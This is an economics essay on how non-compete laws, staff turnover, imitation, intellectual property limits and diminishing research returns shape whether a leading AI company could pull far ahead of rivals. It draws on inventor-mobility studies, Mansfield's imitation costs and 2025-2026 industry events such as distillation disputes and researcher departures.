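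Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, used patents to follow 98,468 inventors who had worked in Michigan or in ten other states that still did not enforce non-competes. They counted a job change when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different employer. After 1985, Michigan inventors outside the car industry changed jobs 19.8 per cent less than the comparison with other states would predict. That figure comes from a draft. In a later review, *Non-compete Agreements*, Marx and Fleming put the relative drop at 8.1 per cent, which is the safer figure to use. The effect was strongest among inventors with narrow specialties or with skills tied to their employer's own technology. Job changes in Michigan still rose, but more slowly than elsewhere.

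Non-competes can also destroy know-how. Marx interviewed 52 patent holders in speech recognition and found that a quarter of those who had signed a non-compete and then changed jobs left the field. The contract alone was enough to make them leave, since their employers hadn't sued any of them. When a speech engineer takes a general programming job, the old employer loses the engineer's know-how without any rival gaining it.

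### More spending, fewer patents

Keeping staff is useful to a firm only if it leads to better research. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, scored how easily employers in each American state could enforce non-competes from 1991 to 2014. They compared states that changed their rules with states that didn't. When a state made enforcement easier by an average amount, its citation-weighted patent output fell by 16 to 18 per cent, and the effect lasted at least ten years.

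The results for publicly traded companies are the most relevant to a firm's research loop. After a typical tightening, these companies raised their research spending, relative to their assets, by about 10 per cent, as one would expect if they were less afraid of training people for their competitors. Yet they filed 27 per cent fewer patents.

Johnson and colleagues found two pieces of evidence against the idea that patents fell because firms kept more inventions secret once their staff couldn't leave so easily. Patents also fell in drugs and medical devices, where companies patent almost everything because rivals can learn how a product works by taking it apart, although this estimate is less certain. Companies also did not report relying more on trade secrets.

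It is less clear that fewer job changes explain the drop in patents. Inventors' moves fell by only about 3.5 per cent, which looks small next to the fall in patents. Either a few moves spread a great deal of knowledge, or stricter non-competes also harm innovation in other ways, such as by discouraging start-ups. New businesses in innovative industries did become rarer and created 7 per cent fewer jobs. Johnson and colleagues favor the first explanation, partly because the technologies in which moves fell most also lost the most patents. Reinmuth and Rockall (2023), in *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, also found that stricter enforcement reduces innovation, with the largest effect on the most novel patents.

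All of this concerns rules that bind every employer in a state. A single firm might do very well if it could keep its own staff while still hiring freely from others.

### Why turnover can hurt a firm and help its industry

AnnaLee Saxenian, whose regional history Gilson builds on, used job changes to explain why Silicon Valley pulled ahead of Route 128, the belt of technology companies outside Boston. Semiconductor engineers with patents changed employers eight times as often within Silicon Valley as along Route 128. They took what they had learned to competitors, suppliers and new firms. Former Hewlett-Packard executives alone founded eighteen companies between 1974 and 1984. A Silicon Valley firm could therefore specialize in one stage of a product and rely on its neighbors for the rest. Route 128 companies did most things themselves and expected employees to stay for life. In an interview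 quoted in Providence Business News' *Noncompete-clause tyranny*, Saxenian called the typical Route 128 company "autarkic", or self-sufficient, which recalls Hanson's warning about self-sufficiency.

Saxenian thought the difference was cultural. Gilson thinks the law came first, because California has refused to enforce non-competes since the 1870s while Massachusetts enforced them. Silicon Valley's employers at first sued people who left, and accepted turnover only when the lawsuits failed. Gilson explains that they wouldn't have chosen it because, although every firm gains when engineers circulate, each does best if its own engineers stay while other firms' engineers move. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2002) similarly noted that mobility may increase the region's capacity to innovate and still work against individual firms.

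Comparing two regions can't show whether law or culture mattered more, because the regions also differed in industries, universities and weather. Johnson and colleagues compared many states, which gives better evidence that the law matters.

One of the lawyers whom Marx and colleagues interviewed said that Michigan employers had liked non-competes as a "hiring shield", then realized that they had lost a "hiring sword". The agreements kept rivals from hiring their staff, but also kept them from hiring their rivals' staff. A leading firm, though, gains less than its rival when engineers move in both directions. Suppose the leader knows 100 useful methods and its rival knows 70, of which 60 are the same. Each engineer knows a tenth of the employer's methods, and colleagues know them too, so a firm loses no methods when an engineer leaves. If the firms swap one engineer, the rival learns four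 new methods and the leader learns one.

The leader now knows 101 methods, so its research should go slightly faster, but its lead has shrunk from 30 methods to 27. Whether the swap was good for the leader depends on whether it profits from what it can do or from what others can't do yet.

The number of rivals also matters. If ten rivals each know ten methods that neither the leader nor the other rivals know, the leader could learn 100 new methods from them, as many as it had at the start. A firm that already knows nearly everything its competitors know has little to learn from new recruits, while any employee who leaves could help a competitor catch up. Turnover therefore becomes a bigger problem for a firm the further ahead it gets, and a firm with runaway progress would soon be very far ahead.

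### AI companies in 2025 and 2026

The leading American AI companies are based in California, so they compete for staff under the rules that Gilson described. According to the Economic Innovation Group, only Oklahoma, North Dakota and, since July 2023, Minnesota have similar bans on non-competes. The Federal Trade Commission announced a nationwide ban in April 2024, but a federal court in Texas set it aside that August. The commission dropped its appeal in September 2025, which left the question to the states. Google DeepMind is based in London, where Californian law does not apply, and Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies were using strict non-competes, among other methods, to try to keep elite researchers.

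Two sets of figures show how differently the companies have fared. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) estimated the share of recent hires that each company had kept. Fortune (2026) published data from Zeki, which tracks the movement of AI talent, on how many researchers and advanced engineers each company hired for every one who left.

| Company | Recent hires still there, 2025 (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
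|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

DeepMind hired about twelve people per departure in 2023. Fast-growing companies look good on this ratio because they hire a lot whether or not people leave. Even so, Anthropic was clearly gaining far more outside experience than it was losing. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way, and almost eleven times more likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic than the other way, although larger companies also have more people who could leave.

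Much of the know-how that leaves DeepMind goes straight to competitors. In the year to August 2026, 60 per cent of the people who left joined Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. In June two of the best-known researchers left in the same week, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*. Noam Shazeer, who helped lead work on Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins with AI, went to Anthropic. According to TMTPost's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), Google had paid about $2.7 billion to get Shazeer back from Character.AI, the start-up he had founded, and kept him for less than two years. The payment was part of a deal with the whole start-up, so it overstates what Google would pay for one person's knowledge, but even a payment that large gave Google little control over whether he stayed.

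Smaller firms can lose much of their leadership this way. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) counted four co-founders who had left the start-up Thinking Machines within a year. The fourth, Lilian Weng, was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help build their successors. TMTPost's *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮* reported that by early November 2026 Anthropic had also lost three leaders of its programming tool Claude Code within two weeks, and that the head of product had joined OpenAI.

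Pay offers from rivals also put pressure on people who stay. In the summer of 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally made offers to researchers at rival companies. OODA Loop reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would not match them because that would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta hadn't approached. Refusing to match offers also protects the research budget, because a company that raises pay for a few researchers may have to do the same for everyone who is just as good.

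### Researchers that cannot resign

AI systems that do research would seem to remove most of these problems. A rival can't hire away a firm's copy of a model, and the firm doesn't have to pay the copy more to keep it. Software has neither of the defects that the 2014 reading group found in companies, because a firm can copy it exactly and doesn't have to share the gains with it.

Copying matters most for tacit knowledge, which people pass on slowly because they can't write all of it down. When a company copies a model, it copies the model's tacit knowledge too. It can also copy a group of AI researchers that has worked on a problem for months, together with all its notes and failed experiments. The slow loss that Jaravel and colleagues measured after a death need not happen, because the company can restore a missing team member from a saved version.

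In the growth model, better retention only lowers the yearly loss *d*. The change in bargaining could matter more. If half of each budget increase had been going to higher pay for staff, and none of it does with AI researchers, *e* goes back from 0.5 to 1 and the firm in the example accelerates again. Suppliers of chips and electricity may capture some of that gain, since AI researchers need both.

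AI labor has its own kind of turnover, because companies replace their models. A new model doesn't automatically have the know-how the old one gained on the job, so the company has to pass it on through training or records the new model can use. This takes work, but the company can schedule it, and the old model remains available if something goes wrong.

A firm that replaces most of its human researchers with its own models will lose fewer secrets, but it will also, less obviously, stop learning from people hired from competitors. In the extreme case, it would resemble the Route 128 companies, where researchers seldom moved between firms. Johnson and colleagues' results give some reason to worry, since firms with better protection against departures spent more on research and patented less. The comparison may not hold, because AI models learn from a huge amount of published work, and thousands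 of copies trying different approaches could provide some of the variety that firms now get by hiring.

People also remain a source of leaks for as long as they direct the research. A company might replace a thousand researchers with AI and keep twenty people to choose the projects and judge the results. If each has a one-in-ten chance of leaving in a given year, the company still expects to lose a tenth of its people. But each of them now knows much more of the plan, and in about one year in three at least three of the twenty will leave. Evidence from inventors' deaths also suggests that these losses would hurt more, because losing a highly paid collaborator did more damage than losing a junior one. However, the company could pay each of the twenty up to fifty times as much out of the old payroll, which might keep many of them.

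A departing employee may also become more valuable to a rival. In the past, someone who knew which approach had worked also needed a skilled team and perhaps years to rebuild it. If the rival has AI systems that can do research, a description of the approach may be enough for them to start, even if nobody steals a model or copies a file. Meanwhile, the old employer loses less ability than it would have before, because it still has its models and records.

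## Imitation and the limits of intellectual property

Even if a firm keeps all its researchers, it could still lose its lead, because rivals can copy its products, read its publications or have the same ideas independently. Economists call ideas non-rival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. Two factories can't use the same lathe at the same time, but they can use the same recipe for steel. The recipe may take years to find, but once it is known, another factory can use it at almost no extra cost.

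In 2017, researchers at Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Google paid for that work, but OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek have all built products on it. Google holds a US patent on the design, but it hasn't kept any of those companies out of the market.

### What each legal right leaves open

A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention, usually for twenty years from the application, even if they came up with it independently. In return, the applicant must describe the invention well enough for a skilled reader to reproduce it. Courts refuse patents on abstract ideas and mathematical formulas, and in 2014 the US Supreme Court ruled that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer doesn't make it patentable. An AI company can still patent a specific technical method for training a model, but it would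 struggle to enforce the patent because rivals train their models out of sight in data centers. A US patent also usually takes two years or more to issue, which is a long time in this industry.

Copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself. A competitor may not copy the text of a program but may write its own program that does the same thing. The most valuable part of an AI model is its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. No person writes them, so it is doubtful whether copyright covers them.

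Trade-secret law is a better fit for AI research. It covers any valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret, including abstract methods and records of what didn't work, and the protection has no time limit. But it only forbids improper ways of getting the secret, such as theft, bribery or a broken promise of confidence. A rival that makes the same discovery independently, or buys the product and works out how it was made, hasn't broken this law and may publish what it learned.

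Competitors can imitate a new kind of model within months, as they did with OpenAI's reasoning models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, and hid most of that reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which also reasons at length before answering, and published the method behind it. OpenAI could keep its method secret, but selling o1 showed every competitor that such a method existed.

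### How quickly and cheaply rivals imitate

*Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, by the economist Edwin Mansfield, describes the first attempt to measure the cost of imitation. Mansfield and his colleagues collected data on 48 recent products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the American Northeast. Competitors had already legally imitated 34 of the products, and the innovating firms estimated the cost and time needed to imitate the other 14. On average, imitation cost about 65 per cent as much as the original innovation and took about 70 per cent as long.

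Imitation costs varied widely. For about half of the products, imitation cost either less than 40 per cent or more than 90 per cent of what the innovator had spent. For about one in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had specialized experience that its patents didn't reveal.

Patents did little to prevent imitation. Competitors imitated 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years. The firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11 per cent, with figures of about 30 per cent in drugs and 7 per cent in electronics and machinery. The figure was higher in drugs because, without a patent, a competitor can often work out cheaply what a new drug contains. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper by revealing what the firm had kept secret.

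In a separate study of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally knew about a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months. Details of how a new product or process worked generally leaked within about a year.

These studies date from the 1980s and cover manufactured goods, so the numbers don't apply directly to AI. Mansfield's imitation costs include plant, equipment and marketing. An AI imitator needs expensive computers but can use them for many models, so copying one model may cost less than 65 per cent of what the original cost. Experience can still protect an AI company, as it protected the makers of the products that were no cheaper to copy. The figures also describe single products, and a rival can match a company's current product without matching the research department that is already working on the next one.

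Firms know that patents are weak and rely on other protection. For *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), Cohen, Nelson and Walsh surveyed 1,478 American manufacturing research labs in 1994, asking managers what share of their recent innovations each kind of protection had worked for. Secrecy and lead time (how long a firm keeps an advantage before rivals match it) had each worked for just over 50 per cent of new products, and patents came last. Computer makers relied mainly on lead time. Managers who had decided against patenting an invention most often said that competitors could legally invent around a patent, and many also worried about how much the application would reveal.

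In the survey, secrecy was clearly the most effective protection for new processes, meaning better ways of making things. A process stays inside the plant, where competitors can't examine it as they can a product they buy. Most of an AI company's research know-how is processes, such as ways of choosing training data or keeping a large training run stable. The survey therefore gives some reason to think a company can protect this know-how better than the models it sells. However, the survey covers only manufacturers. It also counts innovations without weighing them by value, and patents that protect only one innovation in ten could still protect most of a firm's profit.

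### How much of the gain the innovator keeps

William Nordhaus, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), compared profits with productivity in American nonfarm business from 1948 to 2001. Profits hardly rose when productivity did, though they should have risen noticeably if innovators had kept most of the gains from better technology. He concluded that innovators captured about 2.2 per cent of the total value of their innovations and that most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices.

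In this estimate, innovators start with about 7 per cent of the value their innovations create, and their profits then shrink by about 20 per cent a year as competitors catch up. If people discount future benefits at about 9 per cent a year, innovators capture 7 × 9 ÷ (9 + 20), or about 2.2 per cent, of the total value.

By the same formula, an AI company could initially capture half the value of an improvement and still end up with only about 2.2 per cent of the total. If its advantage lasts six months on average, its profits decay at 200 per cent a year, and 50 × 9 ÷ (9 + 200) is again about 2.2 per cent. This assumes that the improvement stays useful indefinitely. If something better replaces it after a year on average, the company captures about 18 per cent, because less of the value comes after rivals have caught up. Fast progress can therefore increase the share of each improvement's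 value that the company captures while reducing the total value of each improvement.

Nordhaus's average includes every source of productivity growth, so it is a poor guide to any one company. Studies of individual firms find that innovators keep a larger share of the gains. Mansfield estimated returns on 17 industrial innovations, most of them routine. The median return was 25 per cent a year to the innovating firm and 56 per cent to society.

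One firm's research affects others in two opposite ways, which complicates studies of larger samples. A phone maker's work on batteries may help a car company but take sales from other phone makers. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) distinguished the two effects by separately measuring how close firms were in the technologies they patented and in the markets where they sold. To check that research was causing the gains, the researchers used changes in tax credits, which make research cheaper for reasons unrelated to how promising it is. The researchers found that knowledge spillovers outweighed the sales taken from rivals, and that the return to society was at least twice the return to the firm.

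*Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) repeated the exercise with data up to 2015 and a larger sample of 1,985 firms. An extra dollar of research returned 14 per cent to the firm that spent it and 58 per cent to society. Spillovers rose temporarily during the digital boom of 1995 to 2004, but by the end of the period they were about as large as in the mid-1980s.

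These results suggest that large spillovers are normal, even in decades when computers and software transformed research. But the results are averages across many industries, from years when people did nearly all the research. They also don't show what happens when a firm uses a discovery mainly in its own research, which is the case that matters most for runaway progress.

### What lets one competitor pull ahead

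The averages also hide how much the leader's advantage varies between markets, from a slight lead to nearly the whole market. In 2008 Hanson listed fifteen factors that determine the size of this advantage, in a list reprinted by Hanson and Yudkowsky. He imagined several firms designing the next lawnmower or cell phone and asked how much better the best design would be than the others. The table shows the factors most relevant to copying, alongside the situation at AI companies.

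| Hanson's factor | Effect on the leader's margin | AI companies in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information leaks | Smaller, because rivals copy the best design | Frequent, through publications, products and departing staff |
| Shared standards | Smaller, because rivals can use what leaks | Similar network designs and programming tools |
| Interdependence | Smaller, because suppliers share the gains | Most developers buy chips from the same few makers |
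| Lumpy design | Larger, if quality depends on a few crucial choices | A few large ideas and very many small ones |
| Cumulative advantage | Larger, if winning once helps a firm win again | Growing, as models do more of the research |

Leaks and shared standards reinforce each other. A carmaker that learns how a rival cast an unusual engine block may have no use for the knowledge, but an AI developer that learns how a rival filters its training data can probably try the method within days, because both train similar networks on similar text. Yudkowsky thought that incompatible designs could keep an intelligence explosion inside one project, and he suggested adding "structure variance" to the list.

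Even if design is lumpy, with much of the progress coming from a few large ideas, finding one gives a company a lasting lead only if competitors can't learn it. The transformer was about as large a single idea as AI research has produced, but Google published it. The idea behind o1 gave OpenAI a lead of a few months. Large ideas are harder to hide than small ones because their effects are more obvious.

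Hanson argued that farming and industry spread more evenly than earlier revolutions mainly because information leaked more easily. This is his interpretation of a handful of events, and he listed the factors without saying how much weight each should have. Yudkowsky accepted the factors but gave most of the weight to cumulative advantage and what he called "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

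### How far behind the imitators are

Researchers can measure imitation unusually directly in AI, because anyone can download an open-weight model and test it against the best closed models, whose weights are private. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days that open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. Epoch AI, a research group, did something similar with its own index of general capability, and its *Open-weight models* page also tracks the gap in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute used its own tests of hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The forum analysis *How far behind are open models?* combined 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private.

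| Source | What it compares | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall scores | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 177 days (Amazon's Ergo) |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
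| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The longer lag on private tests suggests that some developers tune their models to public tests, so a three-month gap in published scores may understate the real gap. The gap has both narrowed and widened over time. On the forum analysis's measure, it was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025. AISI found that the gap in cybersecurity was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and had narrowed since.

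Rivals with closed models are even closer to the leader. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points when the Chinese company Moonshot released it in October 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both had 53. Moonshot charged half as much as Anthropic did for Opus 5.5.

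This is extremely fast by Mansfield's standards. In his study, competitors needed about a year just to learn the details of a new product, and AI companies now match each other's products in less time than that. However, a company may use a model internally for months before selling it. Its real lead is then longer than the release dates in the table suggest, unless its rivals are also holding back models.

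### Copying a model by asking it questions

Imitators can learn from the product itself through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The imitator sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This requires only an account, not access to the weights or the training code. American developers forbid customers to build competing models this way, but only by contract, and to enforce the ban they have to spot the offending accounts among millions of ordinary users.

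In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Nobody outside the companies knows how much this has helped them. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quoted an American official who said the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

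Moonshot has said that the gains in its earlier K3 model came from an original design. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, accepts this and adds that K3.1 Pro improved even though Anthropic and other American companies had strengthened their defenses against distillation before its release. This is decent evidence that distillation isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that distillation contributed little. The defenses may have failed, Moonshot could have used answers collected earlier, and a model with an original design can still learn from another model's answers.

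Distillation transfers a model's abilities better than it transfers the knowledge of how to build the model. The imitator doesn't learn which data the developer used or which experiments failed, so it may match the current model but be unable to build the next one. This distinction weakens as models start to do research, because a distilled copy of a model that is good at AI research can also work on its successor.

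### Courts and stolen weights

When a rival gets secrets improperly, a company can sue or ask prosecutors to act, but courts are slow. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Starting in 2022, Ding had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates them, and was involved with technology companies in China at the time. AI hardware had advanced several generations by the verdict, and a conviction can't erase what anyone learned from the files.

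In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI's staff to get xAI's secrets. To win a civil case like this, the plaintiff has to show that the rival obtained or used a secret, and showing that it hired someone who knows one isn't enough.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets a working copy with all its tacit knowledge intact. Before AI, a rival could get the whole skill of a research team only by hiring its members. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. An ordinary one-gigabit connection could send it anywhere in the world in under three hours.

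A less valuable model has already leaked. In early 2023 Meta let selected researchers download the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about two weeks someone had posted them online. Meta still had the model but could no longer control who used it.

A thief still needs enough chips to run the stolen model and doesn't automatically get the training data or the records of earlier experiments. The stolen model also falls behind as the owner's research continues. But if the model can do research, the thief gains AI researchers as good as the owner's were on the day of the theft, and can run as many copies as its computers allow. A single theft can therefore remove most of a leader's advantage, which ordinary leaks almost never do.

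A company can also guard weights physically, which it can't do with human know-how. It can keep them on a few machines and limit how fast data leaves the building. At one megabyte per second, copying that terabyte would take more than eleven days, which gives a security team a chance to notice. Guarding the weights is harder if the company serves customers from data centers around the world, since each data center needs a copy.

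### Keeping the best work inside the company

A company that wants to avoid imitation could keep its best work for itself, like Hanson's UberTool. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists internal use as one of four markets for AI, alongside businesses, consumers and governments, and warns that outsiders see less of what happens in that market. Rivals can't distill a model they can't query, and the company could still earn money from weaker models while using its best one for research.

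A company could also slow imitation by not publishing its research. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to trace how ideas spread through the American economy. Scientific findings most often took 3.3 years to pass from one firm to another, and technology 4.8 years. The study attributes the faster spread of science to the habit of publishing first to get credit. A firm that guarded its science as it does its technology might therefore delay imitators by a year or more, although other differences between science and technology may explain part of the gap.

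Most important, many improvements don't show in the product. If a company finds a way to train the same model with half the computing power, customers see the same model. Scherer (2015) points out that secrecy works better for cost-saving processes than for products, and even a product may depend on production tricks that an imitator has to discover. Suppose a company's technology doubles every year, with half of that growth coming from visible improvements that rivals copy in three months and half from hidden ones that take them eighteen months. The company would then be 83 per cent ahead of its rivals, compared with 19 per cent if all the improvements were visible.

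Such secrets would be easier to keep if AIs did the research. A company can record everything the AIs do, cut them off from the outside world and delete what they have learned when a project ends. Most human staff would leave if a company tried to treat them this way.

Secrecy has worked less well for capabilities that rivals know to be possible. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found a dangerous number of previously unknown security flaws in software, and withheld it from general release. By June, Uren (2026) was arguing in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had advanced so far that withholding Mythos hardly mattered. AISI's and Epoch AI's figures, which put the lag at four to seven months, suggest that this is a little too strong. Withholding a model still seems to give defenders some time, but months rather than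 years.

A hidden method is safer than an announced capability because competitors don't know there is anything to look for. They may still find it by accident, particularly if several companies are running thousands of similar experiments. Nobody has measured how long training methods stay hidden, and the eighteen months in the example is only a guess based on older industries. A company that keeps its best model to itself also gives up the sales it would have brought in, and has to convince investors to pay for something they can't see being used.

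### What three to six months is worth

As in the growth model, a fixed delay puts the leader further ahead when progress is faster. The table shows how many times better the leader's technology is than its rivals', assuming steady progress and a fixed delay.

| Improvement per year | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Doubling | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Tenfold | 1.8 | 3.2 |
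| Hundredfold | 3.2 | 10 |

At 20 per cent a year, few customers would notice the difference, and rivals would catch up before many of them had changed suppliers. At tenfold a year, a leader six months ahead can do things its rivals can't, and charge accordingly. The newsletter Interconnects observes that many people still pay for the most capable closed model, even though open ones keep improving, because each new closed model makes more valuable tasks possible. But CNAS considers it very uncertain how much of the market will settle for cheap models that are good enough, and a lead is worth little to a company whose customers only want help with routine letters.

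However, the delay will probably shrink if progress speeds up, because AI also makes copying faster for imitators. Epoch AI reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. The model started from a public hint and worked out the rest, as a company does when it reconstructs a rival's method. If AI made both invention and imitation ten times as fast, a three-month lead would shrink to about nine days, but the leader would be as far ahead in technology as before.

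The lead would grow only if the leader's private tools sped up its research more than publicly available tools sped up its imitators. At present the imitators' tools are only a few months older. But some parts of imitation, such as building data centers or completing a large training run, may not speed up. If the leader already has the computers and its rivals don't, faster research could widen the gap even if everyone knows the same methods.

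A short lead can also become a long one if the leader uses it to get something that others can't copy. Hanson lists this as "Grab It First", which applies when taking and defending a resource costs much less than the resource is worth. For example, a company that was briefly far ahead might sign contracts for most of the next two years' chip production. Its rivals could then learn all its methods within three months and still lack the computers to use them.

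## Diminishing returns to company research

Even with loyal staff and perfect secrecy, a company's research can bring less progress each year. People call this diminishing returns, but they use the phrase for three different problems, and a company can do more about some than others.

### Three problems with one name

Ideas get harder to find as a field advances, which is the fishing-out effect, *b*, in the growth model. The difficulty depends on how much people already know, so it affects a lone inventor as much as a large laboratory.

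Researchers can also duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results. This stepping-on-toes effect lowers *L* and depends on how many people work at once. If a company gave a tenth as many researchers ten times as long to do the same work, it would lose less to duplication and waiting, but the ideas would be just as hard to find.

Large organizations also often coordinate badly. A discovery in one division may never reach the division that could sell it, and a project that needs six approvals has to wait for the slowest manager. If meetings take up a tenth of everyone's time whatever the company's size, *k* falls by about a tenth, which only raises the threshold the firm has to pass. If that share grows with the company, each 1 per cent rise in know-how brings a smaller increase in useful research, so *e* falls too.

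| Problem | What it depends on | Effect in the growth model | What a firm can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find | How much people already know | Raises *b* | Move into a newer field |
| Researchers duplicate work or wait | How many work at once | Lowers *L* | Plan better or take longer |
| Large organizations coordinate badly | The size of the company | Lowers *k*, and *e* if it gets worse with size | Reorganize or split up |

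Any of these can stop acceleration. The accelerating firm in the earlier examples had *L* = 1, *e* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, so *m* was +0.5. Doubling *b*, halving *L* or halving *e* would each reduce *m* to zero and leave the firm with steady growth.

Coordination overhead depends on the kind of work as well as on size. In *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, the 2012 LessWrong thread about organizations as minds, one participant argued that every large system has this problem. Doubling the processors in a computer cluster less than doubles its speed, because the machines spend more time communicating. Another participant replied that good design can keep this overhead small. In a large database, a few layers of directory servers can route each request, so total communication grows roughly as *n* × log *n* for *n* machines. By that formula, expanding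 from a thousand machines to a million only doubles the communication per machine. If every machine had to communicate with every other, it would rise a thousandfold.

The database can do this because its machines handle separate pieces of data and seldom depend on one another. A hamburger chain is similar, since each restaurant can cook without coordinating with the others. Research departments vary in how easily their work can be divided. A firm can test ten thousand chemicals in parallel, but the engineers designing one aircraft have to agree on where the wing joins the body.

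### How much growth a researcher produces

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. If raising wheat yields by 2 per cent a year once took 100 researchers and now takes 200, research productivity has halved. The paper measures the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average income of men with college degrees, so money spent on equipment counts as the number of people it could have hired.

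Research productivity in this sense can fall even if each researcher adds as much as before, because the same gain in wheat is a smaller percentage of a higher yield. Bloom and colleagues write that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. In Jones's equation, their measure falls if *b* is above zero, or if *L* is below 1 and more people work at once. They set *L* to 1 for their main results, and the decline remains when they lower it to three-quarters.

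"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports a decline in research productivity in almost every area it examines. Productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year in research on crop yields, and at a similar rate in research on treating cancer and heart disease. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

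Bloom and colleagues studied research productivity in individual companies using the accounts of publicly traded American firms from 1980 onward. They couldn't count improvements in every product a firm sells, so they used broader signs of success, which *Big ideas are getting harder to find* (2017), a Stanford news report, lists as growth in sales, stock market value, employment and revenue per worker. Research productivity fell in more than 85 per cent of the firms, and the average decline was about 10 per cent a year. At that rate, a firm has to double its research effort about every seven years to keep growing at the same pace.

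Research productivity rose from decade to decade at a small minority of firms in the sample, so falling productivity is normal for a company but not inevitable.

These results bear most directly on whether one company could pull further and further ahead of the rest, but they are also the weakest in the study. Bloom and colleagues concede that the company data are poorer than the data on chips and crops. Sales can rise because of an advertisement or fall because a competitor cut its prices. Firms also tend to grow fastest when they are young and have few researchers, so a start-up that becomes a giant will usually show falling research productivity by this measure, even if new ideas are no harder to find.

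### Better research that becomes obsolete sooner

If research had become 10 per cent less productive every year, managers should have noticed and cut back. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, point out that companies have spent more instead. This isn't conclusive, since a small improvement is worth more to a company with larger sales. But their paper also has evidence from Census Bureau surveys of American manufacturers between 1976 and 2018, which include many small firms.

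Ando and colleagues added up each firm's past research spending and subtracted a share every year for knowledge that had become obsolete. They estimated the percentage by which a firm's output rises when this research stock is 1 per cent larger. That elasticity rose substantially over the four decades. The return on an extra dollar of research stock doubled, whether they assumed that 10 or 30 per cent of the stock became obsolete each year.

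Ando and colleagues explain that growth has been slow despite better research because rivals' research has improved too. A company normally invests until the return on another dollar of research just covers its cost. That cost includes interest, the after-tax price of research, and the value the firm will lose when its knowledge becomes obsolete. Interest rates and the after-tax price have fallen, so if returns doubled, obsolescence must have increased. Ando and colleagues also found that firms reduce their own research when rivals invest more, and they used this response to infer that rivalry has grown sharply since 1990. They give the example of VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program introduced in 1979 that soon faced more than 18 rivals. Lotus replaced it as market leader after releasing a better design in 1983.

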